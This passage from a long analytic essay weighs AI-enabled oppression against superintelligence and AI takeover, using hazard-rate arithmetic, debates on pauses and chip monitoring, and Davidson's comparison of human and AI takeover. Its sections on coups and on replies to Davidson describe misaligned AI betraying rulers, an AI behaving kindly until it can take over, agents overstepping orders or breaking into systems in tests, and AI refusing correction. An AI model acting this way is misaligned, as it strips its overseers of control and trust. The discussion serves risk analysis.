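The two outcomes might also arrive together. The formula rules out an exact tie, but a laboratory could build a superintelligence and its owners could use it to seize power within weeks. Calling either outcome "first" would then be almost meaningless. We can allow for this by adding a third hazard rate for both arriving at once. If the first example's 10% for superintelligence is split into 6% for superintelligence alone and 4% for a joint arrival, the chance that they arrive together within 25 years is 32%. The chance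 that superintelligence clearly comes first falls from 79% to 48%, and the chance that oppression comes first stays at 16%.

There is no historical base rate for global oppression, but researchers can count how often countries have become autocracies and ask how AI might change that rate. The fact that nobody has ever ruled the whole world is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the annual chance of a world tyranny had been 1.5% for the past 200 years, there would still have been a 5% chance that none arose. The historical record is therefore little help in choosing between an annual rate of 0.001% and one of 0.5%, and it includes no period in which rulers had AI that could replace their soldiers.

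## How each path speeds or slows the other

The formula for competing risks treats the yearly chances of oppression and superintelligence as separate numbers, but many decisions change both. A government that races to build superintelligence may also concentrate power, and one that bans it may need new powers to enforce the ban. Such decisions affect which outcome is likely to come first only if they change one chance proportionally more than the other. If a race doubles both chances, each outcome is likely to come sooner, but the odds of which comes first stay the same.

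### How a race could concentrate power

A race gives governments a reason to keep the best AI secret. Boaz Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, describes one way this could happen in the United States. Barak is a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, but speaks only for himself in the essay. In his scenario, people turn against AI because they blame it for job losses. Terrorists then use AI in a serious attack, and the government panics and stops companies from releasing new models to the public. Only the laboratories and the national security agencies now use the best AI. China stops publishing its models and begins a secret programme. Each side fears the other, as in the race to build the hydrogen bomb, until one thinks it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

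Barak's scenario ends in war rather than dictatorship, but well before the war, a few executives and officials have AI that nobody else can use or inspect. Forethought lists such exclusive access among the developments that would make a coup more likely.

Nuclear technology is the usual precedent for how governments might handle AI. The essay *AI regulation is unsafe* points out that governments regulated nuclear technology strictly and cracked down on civilian use, but still raced one another to build weapons. It predicts that governments will also want AI for policing and propaganda. The nuclear precedent is better evidence that governments will develop AI in secret than that they will use it to oppress people. The United States built its bomb in secret and gave the president sole authority to use it, yet Americans went on voting presidents out of office. However, nuclear weapons are little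 use for controlling a country's own citizens, whereas AI that can read their messages and do officials' work would be very useful.

Competition can also spread power. If several companies sell similar models to the public, a ruler has no monopoly on AI, and Barak is wary of safety measures that would leave fewer competitors. A commercial race therefore seems less likely to end in oppression than a race between secret government projects. Both kinds of race bring superintelligence closer, which leaves a would-be ruler less time to build an oppressive order first. A secret race may mainly raise the chance that superintelligence and oppression arrive together, because whoever runs the winning project could use it to seize power.

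### Slowing AI down

Slowing AI could prevent an AI takeover but give rulers more years to use weaker AI against their subjects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide halt led by the United States and China, potentially for decades. Training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP (single arithmetic operations) would be illegal, training with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and smaller projects would be unrestricted. For comparison, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train its model R1.

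This agreement would let people, including the police, keep using existing AI. China's face recognition would keep working, and other governments would have decades to install similar systems.

How much a halt would help rulers depends on how capable AI is when the halt begins. Scher and colleagues want it to begin before AI can automate AI research, when rulers would still depend on soldiers, officials and workers. Stopping after AI can replace those people but before anyone builds a superintelligence would be much more dangerous, because it would lengthen the period in which rulers could gain lasting control.

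Yet some people who fear AI takeover would most like to pause at about that point. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI regulation is unsafe*, one participant guessed that a one-year pause around the time of AGI would have roughly half the benefits of a ten-year pause. A year is probably too short to build an oppressive order from nothing, but it might be long enough to finish one that is already partly built.

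Supporters of a slowdown reply that people could use the extra time to strengthen their institutions. Scher and colleagues think world leaders will want at least several years to deal with concentrated power, and suggest that leaders could keep the restrictions in place until they have done so.

To offset the added risk from a slowdown, people would have to use the extra time to make oppression much less likely. In the earlier example, cutting the yearly chance of superintelligence from 10% to 3% raised the chance that oppression comes first within 25 years from 16% to 29%. Bringing it back down to 16% would require halving the yearly chance of oppression, from 2% to 1%.

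A country could use that time to strengthen its checks on the executive. Barak notes that American law doesn't anticipate what AI can do in surveillance, and that courts and Congress have adopted AI much more slowly than the executive branch. But he doubts that a pause would automatically lead anyone to fix this. Governments reacted to COVID-19 within weeks but have taken decades over climate change, and the dangers of AI may be more like climate change because they are gradual and politically contested. Delay can also make things worse. If a government is steadily weakening its courts and legislature, ten more years without superintelligence may just let it weaken them further.

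The effect also depends on who slows down. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A longer American pause could let a country that already has an oppressive order take the lead. A joint pause avoids this, but the Chinese government would be one of two founding members of the council that runs the agreement. Barak worries that a pause could entrench today's leading laboratories, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the countries that had already tested a bomb. But a slowdown doesn't have to leave AI in a few hands. The AI Futures Project's plan for one calls for complete openness about research and wide access to AI, which pleasantly surprised Barak.

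### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Enforcing a limit on AI might require the surveillance that people fear from a dictator. The argument goes back to Bostrom's 2019 vulnerable world hypothesis. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people have very diverse motives.

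If anyone could destroy a city with materials from a hardware shop, and one person in a million were willing to do it, the world would have about 8,000 potential attackers. Punishing them afterwards would not save the cities, so Bostrom argued that the police would have to stop them in advance. He described a world in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck, AI analyses the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He calculated that if this cost about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of the world's output.

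Bostrom did not conclude that anyone should build such a system. He recognised that it could protect despots from rebellion, and that a future tyrant could switch on even a system left on standby. But he thought waiting could be a mistake, because the system would take years to build and the danger might appear within days. Starting a careful project in calm times might even prevent a panicked, more oppressive one later.

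Superintelligence would fit this argument if it were likely to cause a catastrophe and many people could build it. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes how governments could then introduce surveillance that is necessary to stop people from using dangerous AI, but that suffers "mission creep" or outlasts the emergency. This has happened on a small scale, for example when officials in Henan used pandemic health codes to keep bank customers from protesting. Martin thinks a lasting worldwide totalitarian order is unlikely because totalitarian states are rare, but he presents his ratings as first impressions.

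Mass surveillance might also create some of the people it is supposed to stop. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that totalitarian repression drives some of its victims to want to destroy civilisation. His main example comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which an astrophysicist invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. Because the example is fictional, it isn't evidence of how often repression has this effect. Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, so that governments could restrict the few dangerous ones and leave people alone. Superintelligence is already a well-known possibility, so the difficulty is how to restrict it.

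### Barnett's objection

In the 2024 LessWrong discussion, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett gave the risk of totalitarianism as one reason to oppose very strict controls on AI. He had explained the mechanism in an earlier post about indefinite pauses. *AI pause will likely backfire* cites that post to support its claim that enforcing a pause would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent global tyranny.

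Barnett argued that a country could become enormously rich by breaking a worldwide ban, so maintaining the ban would probably take something close to a world government. As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, the authorities would have to watch smaller and smaller computers and stop researchers from sharing ideas. Barnett concluded that a ban would probably need a global police state to last more than a few decades.

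Research cited by Scher and colleagues supports part of this. It found that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 100 in a little over four years. A developer could then match a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today with only 10^22 FLOP, the level below which nobody would check. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous if this continued, but they think it would be wrong to monitor them.

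Their answer is to ban the research that improves training methods. This means watching people as well as machines, but they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. They would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. This would be far less intrusive than Bostrom's tags, but governments would decide which ideas scientists may pursue. If the ban failed to stop the research, governments would have to choose between watching many more people and letting the limits fail. Barnett's objection is therefore much stronger against a ban lasting decades than against one lasting a few years.

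People also disagree about Barnett's objection because they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Barnett put the chance of an AI catastrophe at not much more than 10%. Another participant in the *AI regulation is unsafe* discussion argued that people who put it at 10% and people who put it above 80% are no longer natural allies. He thought the regulation that the more worried group considers sufficient has a significant chance of causing a totalitarian catastrophe.

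A third participant, whose parents had lived under totalitarianism, replied that AGI itself makes totalitarianism more likely and supported a pause partly for that reason. Scher and colleagues agree, because they think that if a company builds an aligned superintelligence under present conditions, perhaps one to ten people will control it, with little to stop them from ruling permanently. This argument is convincing if superintelligence is only a few years away without a ban. If it is 40 years away, a ban would create the dangers of monitoring now in order to prevent a concentration of power that might be decades off.

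### Monitoring chips instead of citizens

It may be possible to enforce a limit for some years without watching the public, because training the most capable AI takes thousands of specialised chips. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2023 were advanced data-centre AI chips, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). A handful of companies design these chips, manufacture them and supply the machinery, so inspectors could track the chips from the factory without monitoring anyone's phone or laptop.

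Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s were worth about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10^15 useful operations a second, together they would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

The inspectors would mostly watch equipment inside the monitored buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends joint checks on everything that enters or leaves, and cameras aimed at the chips so that nobody can remove or modify them. It rates the entry and exit checks as highly feasible within two years. O'Gara and colleagues discuss building controls into the chips themselves. These controls could report the chips' location, limit how many work together, or stop them from running without a licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*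 (2025) proposes sealing each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, which could confirm that a training run stayed within the limit without revealing the company's secrets.

The built-in controls are the least certain part. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) noted that nobody had proven hardware-based monitoring at scale and that a well-resourced attacker might defeat some versions. Barak warns that developers might disguise training as ordinary use of a model. He still thinks a verified pause should be among the options, but adds that very intrusive checks could themselves concentrate power.

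These controls could also help a government abuse its power. O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless designs could let governments spy on citizens or suppress legitimate activities. Licences seem especially risky, because whoever issues them could shut off the AI that a newspaper or an opposition party relies on. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that the power to change a chip's rules could belong to anyone from its owner to a quorum of states. A quorum would make it harder for one government to abuse the system, but it wouldn't help if the governments agreed to abuse it together.

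Even so, secret police could learn very little about who opposes the government from a record of where the chips are. Foreign inspectors might also notice if a president or general were secretly training AI for a coup. Limiting AI through chip monitoring therefore seems unlikely to bring oppression much closer, as long as training still takes large numbers of specialised chips.

### What autocracies have done with new technology

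If an oppressive order comes first, its rulers might delay superintelligence by restricting AI for fear of losing control, or through censorship that makes scientists less productive. They might also bring it closer by spending heavily on AI to strengthen their rule.

The Soviet Union did well at large projects with a clear goal. It tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, and launched the first satellite in 1957. It did badly when officials decided which ideas were acceptable. Stalin supported the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and Soviet biologists could not work openly in the field from 1948 until the mid-1960s. In the late 1960s, Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's computers, which kept the country behind. Nazi Germany built the first long-range ballistic missile, but it also drove out Jewish physicists, some of whom helped build the American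 bomb.

A few cases suggest, but can't establish, that oppression would delay superintelligence less if building it mainly takes money and engineering than if it takes a new theory. Progress in AI now depends heavily on chips and electricity, and Barak notes that China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. The six-month gap that Scher and colleagues estimated suggests that one-party rule hasn't kept Chinese companies far from the frontier. Beraja and colleagues found that police contracts even helped Chinese face-recognition companies develop more products. If LeCun is right that superintelligence requires a different kind of AI, oppression might delay it much more.

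Oppression in a single leading power is more likely to keep the AI race going than to end it. Rulers who fear a technology often restrict the public's access and keep their own. The Soviet authorities kept photocopiers under lock while they built missiles. A modern ruler could similarly ban private AI research and fund a secret state laboratory. Giving up the research would be dangerous for any ruler with a serious rival, which is why Bostrom's case of permanently blocked progress involves a movement that dominates the world.

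### Coup leaders who lose control to AI

A ruler who uses AI to seize power might then lose that power to the AI. In an online discussion of Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, one participant pointed out that a coup leader has to trust AI to carry out the coup. He can't easily have people supervise it, because most of them would oppose him. He would therefore remove human oversight just when a misaligned AI could gain most from betraying him.

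The same participant thought a successful coup would be a sign that a later AI takeover was less likely, because an AI that was able to take over a country and then handed power to the person who gave the orders is probably well aligned. Another participant disagreed, because a misaligned AI might keep a human leader for as long as he was useful, for instance in dealing with foreign governments. The leader himself might not know whether the AI was loyal or only using him, so an apparent oppressive order could be an AI takeover that could no longer be reversed.

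This danger grows as a ruler relies more on AI to make his order permanent. A general who plans a coup with a chatbot and carries it out with human soldiers still has the soldiers if the AI turns out to be misaligned, but a ruler who has replaced the army, the ministries and the security service with AI has nobody left to turn to if it disobeys.

A ruler might be able to use some AI systems to check others. Barak thinks the failures of current models are "bounded", meaning that a model may misunderstand a task or break rules to complete it, but doesn't secretly work towards an unrelated goal. If so, an AI monitor is unlikely to conspire with the AI it monitors. Barak admits that more capable models might learn to scheme. Even an automated army that didn't scheme could be disastrous for its ruler if it overstepped its orders, as the agents behind the pauses of 2026 did.

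Many measures that would prevent an AI-enabled coup would also make an AI takeover harder. They include independent audits for hidden loyalties, openness about what the best models can do, and security that stops insiders from tampering with training. The two aims conflict over obedience. An AI that refuses to help with a coup has to judge its orders for itself, and Barak doesn't want AI to have that much independence. He also thinks that an AI in a classified facility would know too little about the outside world to recognise a power grab. He would rather give strong AI to the courts, legislators and journalists who watch the government.

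### When superintelligence arrives under an oppressive order

If an oppressive order still exists when superintelligence arrives, its future depends on who controls the superintelligence. If the ruler does, his order may become permanent. If nobody does, his rule probably ends in an AI takeover. A democratic rival with its own superintelligence could force him out or leave him in place in exchange for his cooperation. A company or faction inside the country might overthrow him and rule in the same way.

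A ruler who takes power five years before superintelligence arrives has five years to put loyal people in charge of the laboratories. If he loses power a year before it arrives, his successors decide who controls it.

Barak worries that democracies could concentrate control in a similar way for safety. Letting only the government and a few trusted companies use the best AI would make misuse by terrorists harder, but it would also give those few a large advantage over everyone else. He accepts narrow restrictions against specific, measurable risks. Otherwise he would release powerful models widely and have AI monitors look for misuse, under strict rules about what they may report and with no human access to the data. In his example, a North Korean intelligence officer may as well try an American model if the worst that can happen is a refusal, but may decide against it if using the model could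 expose his whole operation.

Barak's argument is strong where the alternative is a secret government monopoly, but his solution has weaknesses. A government that gained control of the monitors could rewrite their rules to search for dissent. Wide release also does little to spread power if companies keep much better models for their own research. And wide release has to happen before an oppressive order arises, because afterwards the ruler decides who may use AI. Barak's employer sells access to its models, so his preference for wide release should be treated with some caution, though this doesn't refute his argument.

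### Conditions that favour each order of arrival

| Condition | Order of arrival it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race openly and sell similar models to the public | Superintelligence first | Would-be rulers have less time and no monopoly on AI |
| Governments race in secret | Both together | Whoever runs the winning project could use it to seize power |
| The world halts AI while rulers still need soldiers and workers, and strengthens its institutions | Neither for a long time | Lasting control and superintelligence both stay out of reach |
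| The world halts AI after it can replace soldiers and workers | Oppression first | The halt lengthens the interval in which lasting control is possible |
| Governments enforce a halt by watching the whole population | Oppression first | The means of enforcement are also the means of control |
| An oppressive leading power has strong rivals | Oppression first, with superintelligence possibly soon after | Its rulers can't afford to leave the race |
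| One oppressive order controls the whole world | Oppression first, with superintelligence late or never | No rival forces its rulers to continue AI research |
| A coup leader relies on misaligned AI | AI takeover during the coup or soon after | He has removed the people who could have stopped the AI |

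## Which outcome would be worse

The more likely or earlier outcome isn't necessarily the more important one. A 5% chance of a disaster that would kill a million people deserves more attention than a 50% chance of one that would kill a thousand. Likewise, an oppressive order that arises in 2030 and collapses in 2040 may do much less harm than a catastrophe in 2050 that nobody survives.

Superintelligence could cure diseases and make everyone rich, or it could kill everyone. A comparison with oppression therefore has to count the good outcomes of superintelligence as well as the bad ones, which are mainly AI takeover and human extinction.

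### Deaths, duration and recovery

The Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and Maoist China together killed about 110 million civilians, by the estimates Caplan cites in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Human extinction today would kill more than 8 billion people, over 70 times as many.

Deaths are a poor measure of how bad a permanent oppressive order would be, though. Caplan observes that after Stalin, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet population afraid. He also thinks drugs or genetic engineering might one day make people so docile that a totalitarian government would hardly need violence. Most of the harm would then come from how people had to live, and it would grow with each generation.

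| | Temporary oppression in one country | Permanent global oppression | Extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | Up to about 1.4 billion at a time | Everyone alive and everyone born later | Everyone alive; nobody is born later |
| Severity | From censorship to mass murder | The same range | Death |
| Duration | Years or decades | As long as humanity lasts | Forever |
| Chance of recovery | Fairly good, though another autocracy may follow | None | None |
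| Future lost | Usually little | Much or nearly all of its value | All of it, at least for humans |

An oppressive order can ruin the future even if it eventually ends. In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, Ord writes that a dystopia can be an existential catastrophe without lasting millions of years, as long as it destroys almost all of humanity's potential. It could do this by leaving a society that is much more likely to die out than to recover.

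Caplan argues that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, so their leaders miss disasters that others can see coming. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A totalitarian world government that made a similar mistake about an engineered virus could itself cause human extinction. But Caplan adds that totalitarian governments are in some ways better equipped to deal with the disasters they do take seriously.

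### Future generations and extreme suffering

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) roughly estimated how many lives extinction would prevent. If humanity lasts a million years, with 8 billion people alive at a time and an average life of 80 years, 100 trillion people will live. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction is then an expected loss of 100 million lives. For someone who counts future lives this way, only permanent oppression is comparable to extinction, and temporary oppression matters mostly because it might change humanity's chance of a long and good future.

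Other people think it's no loss if someone never comes into existence. On that view, extinction means about 8 billion early deaths, which is terrible but limited. They may still care about people who will exist, and 100 trillion people could live without freedom under a permanent global order. They might therefore rank permanent oppression as far worse than extinction, especially if most of those lives were miserable.

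The ranking also changes for someone whose priority is to prevent extreme suffering. Extinction ends human suffering, whereas a cruel ruler could use advanced technology to keep his victims alive. 80,000 Hours points out that a regime could also rule over simulated beings, so if such beings can suffer, there might be many more victims than humans. The regime could reset the simulation whenever it was about to lose control.

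Human rulers may be the greater danger. Althaus argues in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* that some people are so malevolent or fanatical that even long reflection might not give them decent values. Solving alignment would then not be enough to secure a good future, because AI might faithfully carry out terrible wishes. He thinks this matters more to people who want to prevent extreme suffering than to those who mainly want an excellent future.

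*Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* argues that telling an AI how to build a hell would take about as much information as telling it how to build a utopia. Developers who can't aim an AI at either would probably end up with one that has random goals and kills people quickly. Extreme suffering therefore becomes a serious risk mainly once AI does what it's told, and the risk then depends on who gives the orders. The weakness of this argument is that an AI could be partly aligned, so that it might care about keeping people alive without caring how they feel.

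### Survival without freedom

A permanent order might also treat people well. *All Watched Over* (2026) discusses the idea of a benevolent AI dictator, a powerful AI that cares about people and looks after them. Amodei has suggested, with considerable uncertainty, that AI systems with human values might one day decide how to distribute resources.

Someone who cares only about how well people live might prefer this to most present governments, but anyone who values self-government for its own sake would consider it a serious loss even if the AI never made a mistake. People would also have no way to correct any mistake it did make.

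The political philosopher Chris Bertram (2026), in *Into the darkness?*, considers that loss very serious. Writing in September, when the news was full of warnings about extinction, he feared that AI would be a means of "endless tyranny" even if humanity survived. Political philosophers have spent about three centuries working out what a society of free and equal people would be like, and he fears that such a society is becoming unimaginable.

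Bertram expects resistance to fail because resisters have to find one another and make plans, and AI could read those plans in real time and send the police. He thinks it might even become impossible to hide the regime's victims, as some Germans did under the Nazis. People hiding in a basement would change the readings from smart heating and other devices, which would make the house stand out from its neighbours.

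Bertram calls this deep pessimism and hopes he is wrong. He accepts that institutions still constrain some of the rulers he fears, and that old age will remove others. His basement example is weaker than it looks, because a visiting grandmother changes the same readings as a fugitive, and family visits are far more common. One reader objected that Giorgia Meloni, whom Bertram lists among leaders who may be hard to remove, has governed Italy much like an ordinary conservative. That is a fair point about Meloni, but it doesn't address what a more ruthless leader could do with the same tools.

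### Davidson on human and AI takeover

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) compares a person who uses AI to take over the world with an AI that takes over for itself. He leans towards thinking that the AI would be less bad, contrary to the common assumption that a future under human control would be better than one under AI control, whoever the humans are. He presents the essay as a rough note and isn't confident in its conclusion.

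Davidson first argues that evolution rewarded humans for being selfish when they could get away with it, and often for being cruel, whereas developers try to reward AI only for being helpful, honest and harmless. Developers can also watch an AI's behaviour, and even its reasoning, much more closely than society can watch a person. He thinks the models of early 2025 were already kinder and more patient than most people.

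But an AI that takes over is atypical. Its takeover suggests that training failed, perhaps badly, and Davidson thinks this makes AI takeover look worse. Suppose we score the values of humans and AIs, with higher scores being better, and anyone below −2 would seize power. Human scores average 0, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. AI scores average 1, but with a standard deviation of 3 because we know much less about what AI will want. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the AIs that seize power average −3.6 and the humans who do average −2.4, so the AIs that seize power are worse even though AIs as a whole score higher.

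Davidson then gives a reason to discount this result. Whether someone seizes power depends less on their long-term goals than on whether they respect laws and other people's freedom. Developers might fail to make an AI accept limits on its power but still give it fairly good goals. He also expects AI to have goals that humans can recognise, because humans and AI seem to divide the world into similar concepts.

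Davidson expects people who seize power to be unusually self-obsessed, and some could be sadistic or vengeful. An AI with strange goals might do great damage, but it would have little reason to want revenge. Still, a human ruler might become kinder once he was secure and had everything he wanted, since some cruelty is only a means of getting ahead.

Davidson also gives a lot of weight to competence. An AI able to take over would have to be extremely clever, so he thinks it would be less likely than a human ruler to make an enormous mistake, such as mishandling a threat from a rival. It would not have this advantage over a human ruler who followed good AI advice.

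The main weakness he sees in his case is that future AI may get much more of its training from automated tasks, such as writing software, that reward success rather than kindness. Such an AI might use the future for something that has almost no value to people. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests, strengthen this worry. They are limited evidence about what an AI would do with lasting power, but they make it harder to assume that an AI that behaves well in conversation will also behave well in other work.

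### Replies to Davidson

One LessWrong commenter on Davidson's essay *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* thought he was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. If it is hard, an AI's goals may have little to do with what its developers wanted. Kind behavior would be weak evidence of good goals, because an AI with almost any goal has a reason to behave well until it can take over.

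Another reader gave the example of systems that learn the wrong goal in training, such as an AI that was meant to identify tumours but learned to identify the measuring rulers in the pictures. Researchers could recognise that mistake, but the reader expected more complex systems to make mistakes that are harder to understand.

The same reader thought AI takeover was much more likely to cause extinction than a human dictator was. Beyond their physical needs, most of what people want involves other people, even if they only want everyone to cower before them. A dictator would therefore probably keep some people alive, and things could improve while they live.

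A third reader was less sure. Past conquerors needed other people's help, which restrained them. With AI to do everything, someone like Hitler might kill more than 95% of humanity, and a dictator might find AI companions more satisfying than human ones. Even so, a small surviving population has some chance of recovery, unlike an extinct one.

Readers also disagreed about how far a dictator's harm would reach. One argued that few people care much about what happens in other galaxies, so a dictator might make life miserable nearby and leave distant settlers alone. Another replied that a dictator who wanted to live as long as possible would take those galaxies' resources.

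Davidson makes a good case that human takeover could be as bad as AI takeover, particularly for someone who wants above all to prevent cruelty. His case that it would be worse on average is weaker, mainly because AI takeover seems more likely to leave nobody alive. He also compares global takeovers, so even if he is right, it doesn't follow that an oppressive order in one country is worse than a misaligned superintelligence.

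### Shlegeris's estimate

In 2023, a Chinese machine-learning practitioner asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether others also worried that AGI would strengthen totalitarian rule. An alignment researcher replied that he found this very scary and at least 10% as important as the AI takeover risks he worked on. *Isn't the real concern AI-enabled surveillance?* identifies him as Buck Shlegeris.

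Shlegeris's 10% is a minimum for the danger's importance relative to AI takeover, not a probability. If importance means probability multiplied by harm, and AI takeover has a 10% chance of destroying everything of value, then a danger one tenth as important could have a 1% chance of being equally bad or a 10% chance of being one tenth as bad. Shlegeris didn't explain which he meant.

A danger one tenth as important as another may still deserve more than one tenth as much effort if few people work on it. 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people working on the risk that AI will concentrate power.

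But one participant in an online discussion of AI-enabled coups pointed out that human takeover could be the better bet if it removed any risk of AI takeover. Suppose human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value and AI takeover would destroy all of it. Human takeover would then be better if the risk of AI takeover was otherwise above 10%. This conclusion depends on the ruler keeping control of his AI, which he might fail to do. It also depends on the 10% loss, a figure that someone who shares Bertram's values would reject.

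### An example with numbers

The earlier illustrative calculation gave a 16% chance that oppression comes first within 25 years and a 79% chance that superintelligence does. To compare the expected harm, we can count extinction as a loss of 1, permanent oppression as 0.9 and temporary oppression as 0.01. Suppose superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing extinction. If *p* is the share of oppressive orders that turn out to be permanent, then

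expected loss when oppression comes first = 0.16 × (0.9*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*))

expected loss when superintelligence comes first = 0.79 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.079.

If 10% of oppressive orders are permanent, the expected loss from oppression is about 0.016, a fifth of that from superintelligence. If 60% are permanent, the expected loss from oppression is about 0.087, which makes it the greater danger even though it's still much less likely to come first. The two expected losses are equal when about 54% are permanent.

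The reversal comes much earlier for someone who thinks permanent oppression is worse than extinction, and it hardly ever comes for someone who thinks an unfree life still has considerable value.

| Loss from permanent oppression (extinction = 1) | Share of orders that must be permanent for oppression to be the greater danger |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% |
| 0.9 | 54% |
| 2 | 24% |
| 10 | 5% |

The loss assigned to temporary oppression also depends on one's ethics. A loss of 0.01 makes sense if the future is vast and a few bad decades barely affect it. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today might put the loss at 0.5 if the oppression were global. The expected loss from oppression would then be 0.086, even if only 10% of oppressive orders were permanent.

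### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that permanent oppression would be global. If it were limited to a country with a sixth of the world's people, the loss might be 0.15 instead of 0.9. Even if every such order were permanent, the expected loss would be only 0.024. A leading power could do damage out of proportion to its population, because its rulers might go on to control the world.

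Superintelligence could also arrive after a temporary oppressive order. If 90% of oppressive orders are temporary, and superintelligence always follows those and still has a 10% chance of causing extinction, the loss when oppression comes first rises by about 0.014, nearly doubling. Oppression doesn't cause this extra loss if superintelligence would have been just as dangerous anyway. But if a ruler's secrecy raised the chance of extinction from 10% to 20%, oppression would be responsible for half of the resulting loss.

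The most serious omission may be oppression that comes after superintelligence. The example counts every superintelligence that doesn't cause extinction as harmless, although a ruler could use one to make his power permanent. If that happened in 10% of those cases, it would add a loss of 0.064, nearly as much as the loss from extinction. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that superintelligence will probably end liberal democracy even if someone solves alignment. The essay also accepts that making democracy permanent could keep people from finding a better system, so not every departure from democracy should count as a loss.

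The example also leaves out any benefits. If superintelligence turned out well in the other 90% of cases, and each of those cases was worth 0.1 more than a future without it, the expected gain would be 0.071, which would almost cancel the expected loss from extinction. Whether a gain can cancel a loss is another ethical question, since the people who benefit may not be the people who would have died.

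### Measures that help against both dangers

Some preventive measures are worthwhile whichever danger is worse. Audits and openness guard against both coups and AI takeover. Keeping human soldiers in the chain of command also helps, because either a would-be dictator or a misaligned AI would need their cooperation.

Protecting a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, also helps in both cases. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's controls. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader imagined a company that considers its model too dangerous to use for AI research but fails to keep thieves out. Someone able and willing to steal from a large company would probably use the model's power worse than a person chosen at random. Good security would also make it harder for a misaligned AI to copy itself elsewhere.

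Preventing coups and preventing AI takeover still conflict over how obedient AI should be. If developers train an AI to refuse abusive orders but get its values wrong, it might also refuse correction. Obedience would be less dangerous if rules limited who may give orders to the most capable AI and courts could enforce those limits. But the rules would have to survive a government that wanted to remove them.

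Monitoring and restricted access can also reduce one danger while increasing the other, depending on who runs them. Caplan argues that the risk of totalitarianism rises whenever a large movement believes that only great sacrifices can avert a grave danger. His example is environmentalism, but a movement to prevent extinction by AI could use the same justification. This risk is a reason to prefer narrow controls that expire unless legislators renew them, though it doesn't show that the danger from AI is exaggerated.

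Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, told 80,000 Hours that he takes seriously both the argument that AI will kill everyone and the argument that it will create a totalitarian world government. According to *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI*, this helped his views appeal to people who want to speed up AI as well as people who fear it. Much of the opposition to AI regulation comes from fear of centralised power, so a safety proposal may win more support if it also limits what the government can do.

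Even measures against a coup can make oppression more likely if one side controls them. A president who fears that a rival will use AI to seize power might put his own allies in charge of the AI laboratories. Protection against the rival would then depend on people loyal to the president.
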